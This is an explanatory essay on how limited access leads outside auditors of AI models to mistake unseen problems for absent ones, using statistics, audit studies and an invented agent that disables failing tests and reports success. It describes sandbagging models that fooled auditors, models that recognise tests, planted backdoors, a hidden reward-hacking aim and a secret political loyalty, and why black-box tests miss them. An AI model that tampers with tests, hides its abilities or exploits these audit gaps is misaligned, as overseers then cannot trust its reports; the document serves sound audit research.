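# When limited access makes AI auditors mistake invisibility for absence

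## What outside auditors of AI models can and cannot see

An outside auditor of an AI model is a person, an organisation or an AI system that checks the model, or the company behind it, without belonging to the team that trained it. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Many can now also run programs and operate software, and these are called agents. The companies that train the models, called developers, do a great deal of testing in-house. But they also want to sell the models, and much of what an outsider would need to check their claims is confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company accounts and food supply chains get stricter independent checks than AI systems do, although users, investors, insurers and policymakers all have reasons to want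 strict checks on AI too.

The developer usually decides how much the auditor may look at. When that is very little, a report that the auditor found nothing is hard to interpret, because any problems may have been absent or may have been somewhere the auditor could not look.

### Who audits, and what they look for

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by institution. Regulators and trusted third parties typically see more than the public product, while academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically get the same access as any customer. Few organisations audit the most capable models. They include specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its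 *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers have given it access and tokens, in effect credit for using their models.

Some of these auditors test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some look for hidden aims, which might show up as deception or as covert action against instructions. Others attack the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The list of testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) illustrates how they divide the work: SecureBio covered biological risks, Pattern Labs covered network attacks and software vulnerabilities, Apollo Research covered covert and deceptive actions, and FAR.AI covered jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

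Bias is an older subject of outside audits. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It reported that the program's false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose a developer's engineers use their new model as a coding agent inside the company's build tool, the in-house system that assembles and tests its software. When a test keeps failing, the agent sometimes switches the test off and reports success. It does this only in the build tool, which no customer has. An outside auditor agrees to find out whether the model tampers with tests, and receives an API key, which lets the auditor send text to the model and get its replies.

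The usual terms for an auditor's access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added a category.

With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. Unlike reading the developer's documents, this lets the auditor catch an actual failure, together with the input that produced it. The auditor in the example writes 5,000 coding tasks with failing tests that are hard to make pass and sends them through the API. The model either fixes the code or reports that it can't, and never disables a test.

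Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, often the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. These help auditors assess rare answers. If a model gives some harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 100 times will miss it about 99% of the time. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, even if the model never produces it during testing. The auditor still has to think of the answer, or of something close to it. The probabilities do not help in the example, because they describe what the model would do with the auditor's prompts, and none of those prompts puts the model in the build tool.

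White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while it works on an input). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. With this access, an auditor can find things that the model represents internally but does not write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's in-house analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Internal signs that the model thought it was in a test appeared at a rate of 6.5%, while the model said so in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. An auditor who could read only the reasoning would have seen only the lower figure. In the case of the build tool, white-box access might reveal some trace of a readiness to cheat, but the auditor would have to guess what sort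 of situation brings it out.

Casper and colleagues added the category of outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It lets an auditor find problems in how people made or used the model, which may not be visible in the model itself. They cite auditors who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. In the example, this access matters most because the build tool's logs record each test that the agent switched off, and an auditor who could read them might settle the question in an afternoon.

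Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, each including the one before, but outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An auditor with the logs but no access to the model could therefore be better placed to find the tampering than one with all the model's weights but no logs.

Papers also apply these labels inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box information, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it as black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also treat fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box. A plain list of what the auditor received is more informative than a label. For example, no single label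 describes the access METR had when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that it had the final version of the model and a "railfree" one through an API, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire.

### Limits that apply at every level

Two auditors with the same type of access can still see very different amounts, partly because their accounts may have permission to use different records and functions. Good security practice keeps those permissions narrow. Suppose the developer in the example relents and lets the auditor search its logs, but the auditor's account covers only the logs of customer products. A search for switched-off tests returns no entries, just as it would if the agent had never switched one off.

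Short evaluation periods also limit what auditors can find. Charnock and colleagues, in their study of external access, report that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run tests that went wrong, and often find only the obvious problems. Many get less time than that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that miclchen made largely with an AI model and only spot-checked, lists three working days for the UK institute's testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which also had early access to that model, gave no formal assessment because, it said, the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. It therefore produced no null result that could be mistaken for evidence that problems were absent.

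Query limits also restrict auditors, since a long testing period is of little use to someone allowed only a few requests an hour. In July 2026, researchers told Axios that they often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reached its cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the version an auditor tests may differ from the one customers receive. The safeguards around the model may also change. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration. The model can even change during a test. Brundage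 and colleagues say one practical problem for evaluators is that providers under heavy load swap in a compressed or weaker model without announcing it.

Finally, auditors get answers only to the questions they ask. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol focused much more on what the model could do than on whether its aims were sound, because METR thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models. The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending, shows that the choice of question can change an audit's conclusion. Its developer responded to ProPublica's charge of bias by arguing that the program was fair by a different standard, calibration, which roughly means that a given risk score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. An auditor who had checked only calibration might well have reported no bias. Vadlamani and colleagues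 note that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion.

### Null results, and the error people make with them

A null result is the outcome of a test or search that does not find its target. The auditor's 5,000 clean coding tasks and the zero entries from the log search are both null results. They are facts about the searches, and drawing a conclusion about the model from them requires a further inference.

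Two papers explain why a model may have a capability that an auditor's tests don't show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model may fail to perform and still have the competence. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states that a behavioural test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model can do at least what it did in the test, but gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates. A model that holds back can produce the same answers as one that lacks the ability.

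When an auditor reports "we did not see X", it is a mistake to conclude that X is absent if the auditor's access could not have revealed it. One can check for this mistake by imagining that X is present and asking whether the auditor's results would have been different. In the example, they would not. The API does not reach the build tool, so the 5,000 tasks would come back clean whether or not the agent tampers with tests there, and the clean results are not evidence either way.

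Many null results are good evidence. If a model that disables software tests did so in one API session out of ten, 5,000 sessions without it would be close to conclusive. Most real audits fall somewhere between that case and one where the auditor's tasks could not reveal the behavior at all. Even in the latter case, the auditor may be right that the behavior is absent, perhaps because the engineers recently removed it. The inference would still be faulty, because the tasks gave no reason to believe the conclusion.

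Real evaluations often have a limit like the one in this example. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators of frontier models have tested checkpoints through an API. This limits what they can learn about how a model interacts with the systems in which its developer uses it. Mistakes caused by this limit belong to a wider family that Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which someone judges a whole system or organisation from one part of it, as though that part were enough.

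### Where the error happens

An auditor can mistake not seeing a behaviour for its absence when writing the report. The auditor might truthfully write, "We gave the model 5,000 coding tasks through the API and did not see it switch off a test." Someone shortening this for a summary might write, "The model does not switch off tests," which is false. Apollo Research avoided this mistake when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It saw low rates of misbehaviour, but the model often recognised that it was in a test. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

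A developer's summary can omit a caveat like that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other evidence for this, so it is not a plain case of the error. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older model. The overview also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. But it omits Apollo's warning, so a person who reads only that page will not learn that an outside tester thought its own low counts showed very little. In the invented case, the developer's release page might say "independent auditors found no test tampering", which is accurate but leaves out the words "through the API".

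The public can also make this error on its own, even when the auditor and the developer have both worded their claims carefully. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. People believe an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Readers of AI audits have even less to go on because, as Brundage and colleagues report, the contracts that set an evaluation's scope are almost always confidential. METR warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. Most readers never get as far as such a warning. A bank choosing a model sees "independently audited" on the release page and assumes that someone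 has checked how the model behaves inside the developer's own systems, including the build tool.

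## How much a null result can show

The astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939), in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, imagined a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net. Every creature in the catch has gills and is at least two inches long, so the scientist concludes that the same is true of all sea creatures. But smaller creatures slip through the mesh, so the catch would contain none of them however many there were in the sea.

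More fishing does not correct the mistake. A later catch could refute the claim about gills by including a creature without them, but no catch will include a creature that the net cannot hold. One of Eddington's onlookers points out that the scientist could have found the minimum length more easily by examining the net. Similarly, if the auditor in the build-tool example sent another 5,000 coding tasks through the API, the results would look just as clean.

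Eddington was writing about physics, and he thought physicists could reasonably limit their laws to what they can observe, so he sympathized with the scientist who tells a critic that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". An auditor's readers should be less sympathetic, because they want to know whether the agent switches off tests at all, including in places the auditor never saw.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed cases like this in *Philosophical Studies* in 2009 by asking how probable an observation would be under each of two rival hypotheses. The observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A net that can't hold small fish will catch none whether or not the sea contains them, so the catch favours neither hypothesis. Sober's main example was fossils. Suppose biologists would have a 1% chance of finding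 a fossil of some intermediate form if two species shared an ancestor, and no chance otherwise. Finding the fossil would show that the species shared an ancestor. Failing to find it has a probability of 99% if they did and 100% if they didn't, so the failure is only very slight evidence against a shared ancestor.

Medical researchers have often mistaken a failure to find an effect for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many such trials were too small to detect one. In a sample of 71 published trials without a significant result, only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. One trial of two treatments for bleeding veins enrolled 100 patients,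 although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered, but the researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

Treating an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect can delay good treatments. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks found a significant effect. Other researchers pooled the trials and found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to recognize streptokinase's value because the individual trials were inconclusive.

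### Calculating the chance that a problem remains

How much a null result should reduce suspicion depends on three numbers. The prior, p, is the chance that the problem exists, as judged before the audit. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the audit would find the problem if it existed. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that the audit would report the problem if it did not exist.

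Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models and 100 of them have the problem, so p is 10%. The audit finds the problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It catches 90 of the 100 bad models, misses the other 10, and finds nothing in the 900 good ones. That makes 910 null results, of which 10 (1.1%) come from models with the problem. If the audit could not find the problem, all 1,000 models would produce null results, and 100 of them would have it. A model with a null result would then have a 10% chance of having the problem, the same as before the audit.

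In general, the chance that the problem is present after a null result is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of audits in which the problem exists and the auditor misses it. The denominator is that share plus the share of audits in which there is no problem and the auditor reports none. Doctors do the same calculation when a test comes back negative. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* gives the formula for the "negative predictive value", the chance that a person with a negative result does not have the disease. The figure here is one minus that value.

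False alarms matter because a null result is only reassuring if good models produce it more often than bad ones. If d and f are equal, the formula returns the prior. The trial with 100 patients was close to this, since it had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed, and a test at the usual 5% threshold also comes out significant about 5% of the time when they don't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful output. Testers who can break 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones learn nothing about safety when they fail. Kaur therefore regards the attack success rate as the wrong measure of a test's value.

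### What the auditor can see, and what the auditor would notice

The detection probability is d = v × s, where v is the chance that evidence of the problem lies in the part of the system the auditor can see, and s is the chance that the auditor notices it if it does.

People who count animals make the same distinction. In aerial surveys of whales and dolphins, an observer may miss an animal because it is under water, or because the observer is tired and the sea is rough. *Co-Occurrence and Habitat Use of Fin Whales, Striped Dolphins and Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* calls the first error availability bias and the second perception bias. A more alert observer reduces perception bias but not availability bias.

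Suppose an auditor can see a fifth of the places where evidence might be, each equally likely to contain it, and spots visible evidence 90% of the time. Then v is 0.2, s is 0.9 and d is only 0.18. The table gives the chance that the problem is present after a null result, assuming a prior of 10% and no false alarms.

| v (evidence is visible) | s (auditor notices it) | d | Chance that the problem is present |
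|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 8.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 8.4% |
| 0 | any value | 0 | 10% |

An auditor can raise s by writing more varied tasks, reading the answers more carefully or running every test twice. But s cannot exceed 1, so d cannot exceed v, and in this example even perfect testing cannot bring the remaining chance below 8.2%. Getting below that requires a higher v, which only a change in access can provide. A mediocre auditor who can see most of the system therefore does better than a perfect one who can see only a fifth of it.

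The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how this can go wrong. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two ships listened for 31 days for the locator beacons on its flight recorders but heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later interpreted this silence. They put the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance that the sensors would detect a working beacon within range at 0.9, which multiply to 0.72. These two probabilities correspond to v and s. Allowing for the possibility that the aircraft's two beacons had failed independently, they settled on a detection probability of 0.77.

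The wreck was in an area that the ships had thoroughly covered. When French investigators recovered a beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. There was probably nothing to hear, so better listening equipment would not have helped. The 2011 search returned to that area, looked for the wreckage itself, and found it within a week. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both were dead, and the wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that searchers who treated the area as already cleared would not have found the wreck.

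The detection probability is thus an estimate and can be badly wrong. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the testers find the capability in the reference model nine times out of ten, they have some basis for a figure of 0.9. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none publish how often their tests detect the capability in them. A control can also mislead if the model under audit recognises the test and behaves well, while the reference model does not.

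Controls are also much better at measuring s than v. An auditor could train a model to switch off tests whenever it works through the API and confirm that the 5,000 tasks detect this every time, but would still learn nothing about behavior in the build tool.

Coverage, the share of the relevant behaviour or records that the auditor could examine, is not always the same as v either. An auditor who knows how many records exist can calculate coverage, but v also depends on how the evidence is spread. If an agent tampers with tests in 100 places scattered at random, an auditor who can examine 20% of the records will almost certainly have access to at least one case. If all the tampering is in the build tool, an auditor could have access to 99% of the records but none of the tampering.

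### Counting clean trials

Auditors often want to know how frequently a model misbehaves, not only whether it does. If it never misbehaves in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehavior is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for n above 30, because some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no complications.

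The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − r)^n if the true rate is r. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

The bound for 300 clean trials is 1%, so a model with a million uses a day could misbehave 10,000 times a day without contradicting the result. The 5,000 coding tasks give a bound of 0.06%, which still allows 600 incidents a day. To bring the bound down to one incident a day, an auditor would need about three million clean trials. Kaur's figures for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, show how likely a model with a given failure rate is to get through the whole set without a harmful answer. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 requests has only a 0.5% chance. The chance rises to 59%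 if the rate is once in 1,000, and to 95% if it is once in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. Benchmarks tend to use many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, the 300 trials count as roughly 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they all belong to a single attempt.

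The bound can also mislead when it is treated as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose an older model is known to fail 0.5% of the time, and a newer one has passed 300 trials without a failure. Someone who takes the 1% bound as the newer model's failure rate will keep the older model, even if everything else known about the two suggests that the newer one is safer. The paper recommends using all the available information to state what one believes and how uncertain one is.

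Most importantly, the bound holds only for the kind of input the auditor sampled. The 5,000 clean tasks put the rate of tampering below 0.06% for tasks of that sort sent through the API. They put no bound on the rate in the build tool, where it could be 100%. Kaur shows more generally that if the harm is confined to inputs that are very rare in testing and very common in use, a clean test is compatible with almost any rate of harm among customers. To extend the bound from one setting to the other, an auditor has to assume that the two are alike.

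That assumption is often doubtful. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This does not mean the benchmarks are badly designed, because they imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

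### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures doesn't show how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both get a refusal when the auditor tries them, although one would succeed once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such differences to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

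Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured this probability for a few hundred prompts of the kind the model will receive in use. The highest probability among 1,000 prompts is usually greater than the highest among 100, and they found that the increase follows a regular pattern. When they converted each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest elicitation probability among, say, 90,000 prompts.

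To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and checked them against the much larger remainder. The targets were Claude models from Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

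They also found that the overall risk could be high even when no individual prompt was very dangerous, because many tiny chances of success can add up to near certainty over enough attempts.

An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but the forecast is still far more informative than "no failures in 900 attempts". It assumes, however, that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use, so the method addresses the problem of scale but not that of unrepresentative inputs. Unlike real attackers, those in the experiments did not adapt to the model's answers. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Each forecast rests on ten prompts, so it can also vary considerably from one sample to another.

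Limited access also makes these forecasts harder to produce. The efficient way to measure an elicitation probability uses the model's word probabilities, which requires grey-box access. The alternative is to send each prompt many times. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 500 answers per prompt when they did this, which would soon exhaust a tight query limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method that could supply accurate elicitation probabilities for these forecasts, but it samples in the model's activations and so needs even deeper access. And if every prompt the auditor can send has an elicitation probability of zero, as with the build tool, the auditor has nothing to forecast from.

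### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is wrong if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a short proof in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The probability an investigator assigns to a hypothesis before a search must equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding something would increase suspicion, finding nothing must reduce it.

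For example, if suspicion starts at 10%, the audit with a detection probability of 0.18 has a 1.8% chance of finding the problem, which would raise suspicion to 100%. It has a 98.2% chance of finding nothing, which would lower suspicion to 8.4%. The weighted average of the two results is 10%. An auditor who dismissed the null result as meaningless would be making a small mistake.

The proof does not give the size of the drop, but when the prior is low and false alarms are negligible, the drop is roughly proportional to d. With a prior of 10%, a null result lowers suspicion to 9.9% if d is 0.01 and to 1.1% if d is 0.9. The slogan is exactly right for Eddington's net and for any audit that could not have found the problem. It is good practical advice about weak tests, such as the trial with 100 patients, but bad advice about strong ones. Kaur, writing partly in response to critics who consider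 safety benchmarks nearly worthless, argues that for common kinds of harm, a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is substantial evidence of safety. Kaur agrees with the critics about very rare harms. Even 100,000 clean trials would shift the odds between a harm rate of one in 100,000 and half that rate by less than a factor of two, so Kaur thinks evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

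Not everyone accepts that the value of absent evidence depends on how likely it was to turn up. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence of any particular event, yet still treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the event did not happen. Brewer defends this on practical grounds, because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether glaciers later destroyed the traces. An auditor could likewise use an empty search as a prompt to find out whether the logs were complete and whether the auditor's account could read them. But until the auditor has some answers, the empty search does not justify lowering the estimated chance that the agent is switching off tests.

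## Tests that see only a model's answers

In the build-tool example, nothing the auditor typed could have reached the place where the agent misbehaved. In other cases, the auditor could send an input that triggers a behaviour but never does.

### How answers can hide a behaviour

Some behaviours appear only when something in the input triggers them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five small models that each misbehaved in one way, such as ignoring an obvious danger or agreeing with a bad argument, but only when their instructions mentioned that nobody would review the answers. They also built five matching models that never misbehaved, and tried ten attacks on all ten models. Some attacks supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and others asked it to write as someone other than an assistant.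 With 100 answers per attack and model, the attacks drew the bad behaviour from both groups at about the same rate. An auditor who happened to mention that nobody would review the answers would have had a much better chance of finding the hidden behaviour.

Auditors have to guess which prompts to try because there are too many to test them all. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many prompts a random search needs. If a share ε of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the auditor needs 1/ε prompts on average to hit it once, and about 3/ε for a 95% chance, which is the rule of three again. Srivastava also proves that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help much in the worst case, where the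 triggers follow no pattern. If there is a pattern, a good guess could save the auditor most of the search.

Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two hypotheses about a model's aims "behaviorally equivalent" under a test if they predict the same distribution of results. Suppose one model is honest and another is honest only when it thinks it is being tested. If both always recognise the test, their results will match, and by Sober's reasoning the results favour neither hypothesis.

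This has misled auditors in practice. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game in which some models had been built to hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors, who relied heavily on the models' answers, classified only one model in five correctly in the first phase. One of the models hiding its abilities gave answers much like a weaker model's, and the auditors called it "the only model that should be deployed", according to a post about the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging*.

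A dishonest trainer can tamper with a model in a way that tests of its answers will almost certainly miss. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. They proved that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor, a secret mechanism that lets whoever holds a key flip a decision by slightly changing the input. Without the key, no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even for someone who can query both. The proof assumes that the cryptography behind digital signatures is secure.

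The theorem covers an attacker who uses cryptography, but many planted triggers are weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that defines the trigger, essentially by repeating the attacker's training. But Kaneko points out that having the weights does not give the defender those examples. An auditor with only an API starts without the weights or the examples.

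### An auditing game with four teams

Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), asking four teams of human auditors to investigate a model with a secret aim.

The planted aim was to exploit biases in reward models without admitting it. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model using the same descriptions of about 50 supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations, needless decimal places or encouragement to vote. The rebuilt model might therefore end an answer about photosynthesis by suggesting some documentaries.

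An auditor could notice such oddities through an API but could not infer the model's aim from them. A model that keeps recommending films may be trying to get a high score, or it may just have picked up the habit from its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed was the only one with neither the model's weights nor its training data. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors could recover the aim with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

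The game is weak evidence that auditors need more than a model's answers, because only one team worked without the weights and the training data. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as skill or luck, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the one with less access. Even if lack of access did cause the failure, the game's result doesn't establish whether the team needed the weights, the training data or both.

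Repeating the game with people is difficult, because auditors who know the answer cannot play again and there are few experts to recruit. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic had AI agents play instead. A single agent found the aim 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. This makes it more plausible that the human team failed because its access was limited. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, and warns that they sometimes struggle where people would not, for example in keeping track of a long investigation.

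The model's outputs did contain evidence of the aim when it was prompted in the right way. One technique gives the model the beginning of a third-person text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour and lets it continue. In the original experiment, 11.4% of these continuations revealed information about the reward-model biases. At that rate, 30 attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one revealing continuation. A second technique, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, had a rate of 1.2%. An auditor would have to think of these techniques, have an interface that permits them, and recognise the useful continuations among the rest. Both techniques almost entirely failed on the rebuilt model.

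### A model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment concerned a narrower behaviour. They created models that encourage users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, whom the paper does not name. The models do this only if the user already holds extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. With other users, they behave like ordinary assistants.

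The researchers made three such models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In new conversations with the right kind of user, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the user was an extreme supporter of someone else, each showed it at most 1% of the time.

The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty with five black-box techniques. They asked the models about it directly, supplied the start of an answer, supplied the start of some private-looking notes, removed the chat format, or let the models write the user's messages too. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times, giving 30 completions per technique, model and level of knowledge. The levels ranged from almost nothing to the whole secret. The table shows the share of completions that revealed the loyalty, with the five techniques combined.

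| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what sets this loyalty off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | What sets it off and the politician's name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

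For 0 detections in 30 completions, the rule of three puts the detection rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Combining the five techniques gives 0 in 150 and a bound of 2%. These figures assume independent trials, but the 30 completions came from only ten prompts. If a model always responded to the same prompt in the same way, there would effectively be ten trials, and the bound would be 26%.

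These bounds apply only to the auditor's prompts, not to conversations with users. An auditor who wrote "the model shows the loyalty less than 10% of the time" would be wrong about models that show it about 70% of the time to the people who matter. The untrained versions of Qwen-2.5 also scored zero at every level, so the clean results at levels 1 to 3 could not distinguish a loyal model from a normal one.

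Knowing the politician's name made the difference, although the highest rate for any single technique on these three models at level 4 was only 17%. Even a low rate could be enough, because an auditor may need just one convincing answer. The 3.3% for the middle-sized model amounts to five revealing completions out of 150.

A real auditor would find it harder than Lamerton and Roger did to recognise completions that reveal a model's secret loyalty. An AI judge flagged 106 completions across the whole experiment, and the researchers confirmed 71 after checking them against the loyalty they had planted. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret aims to satisfy the questioner, and a real auditor could not rule these out by comparing them with a known loyalty.

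The researchers also ran Petri, an AI auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, 20 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, it gave the trained models scores for concerning behaviour close to those of the untrained models, and a manual check confirmed that the loyalty never appeared. Even with the politician's name, Petri did not clearly separate the two groups. At level 3, Petri had enough information to play an angry extremist, but the model would probably have refused if Petri had chosen the wrong politician to support.

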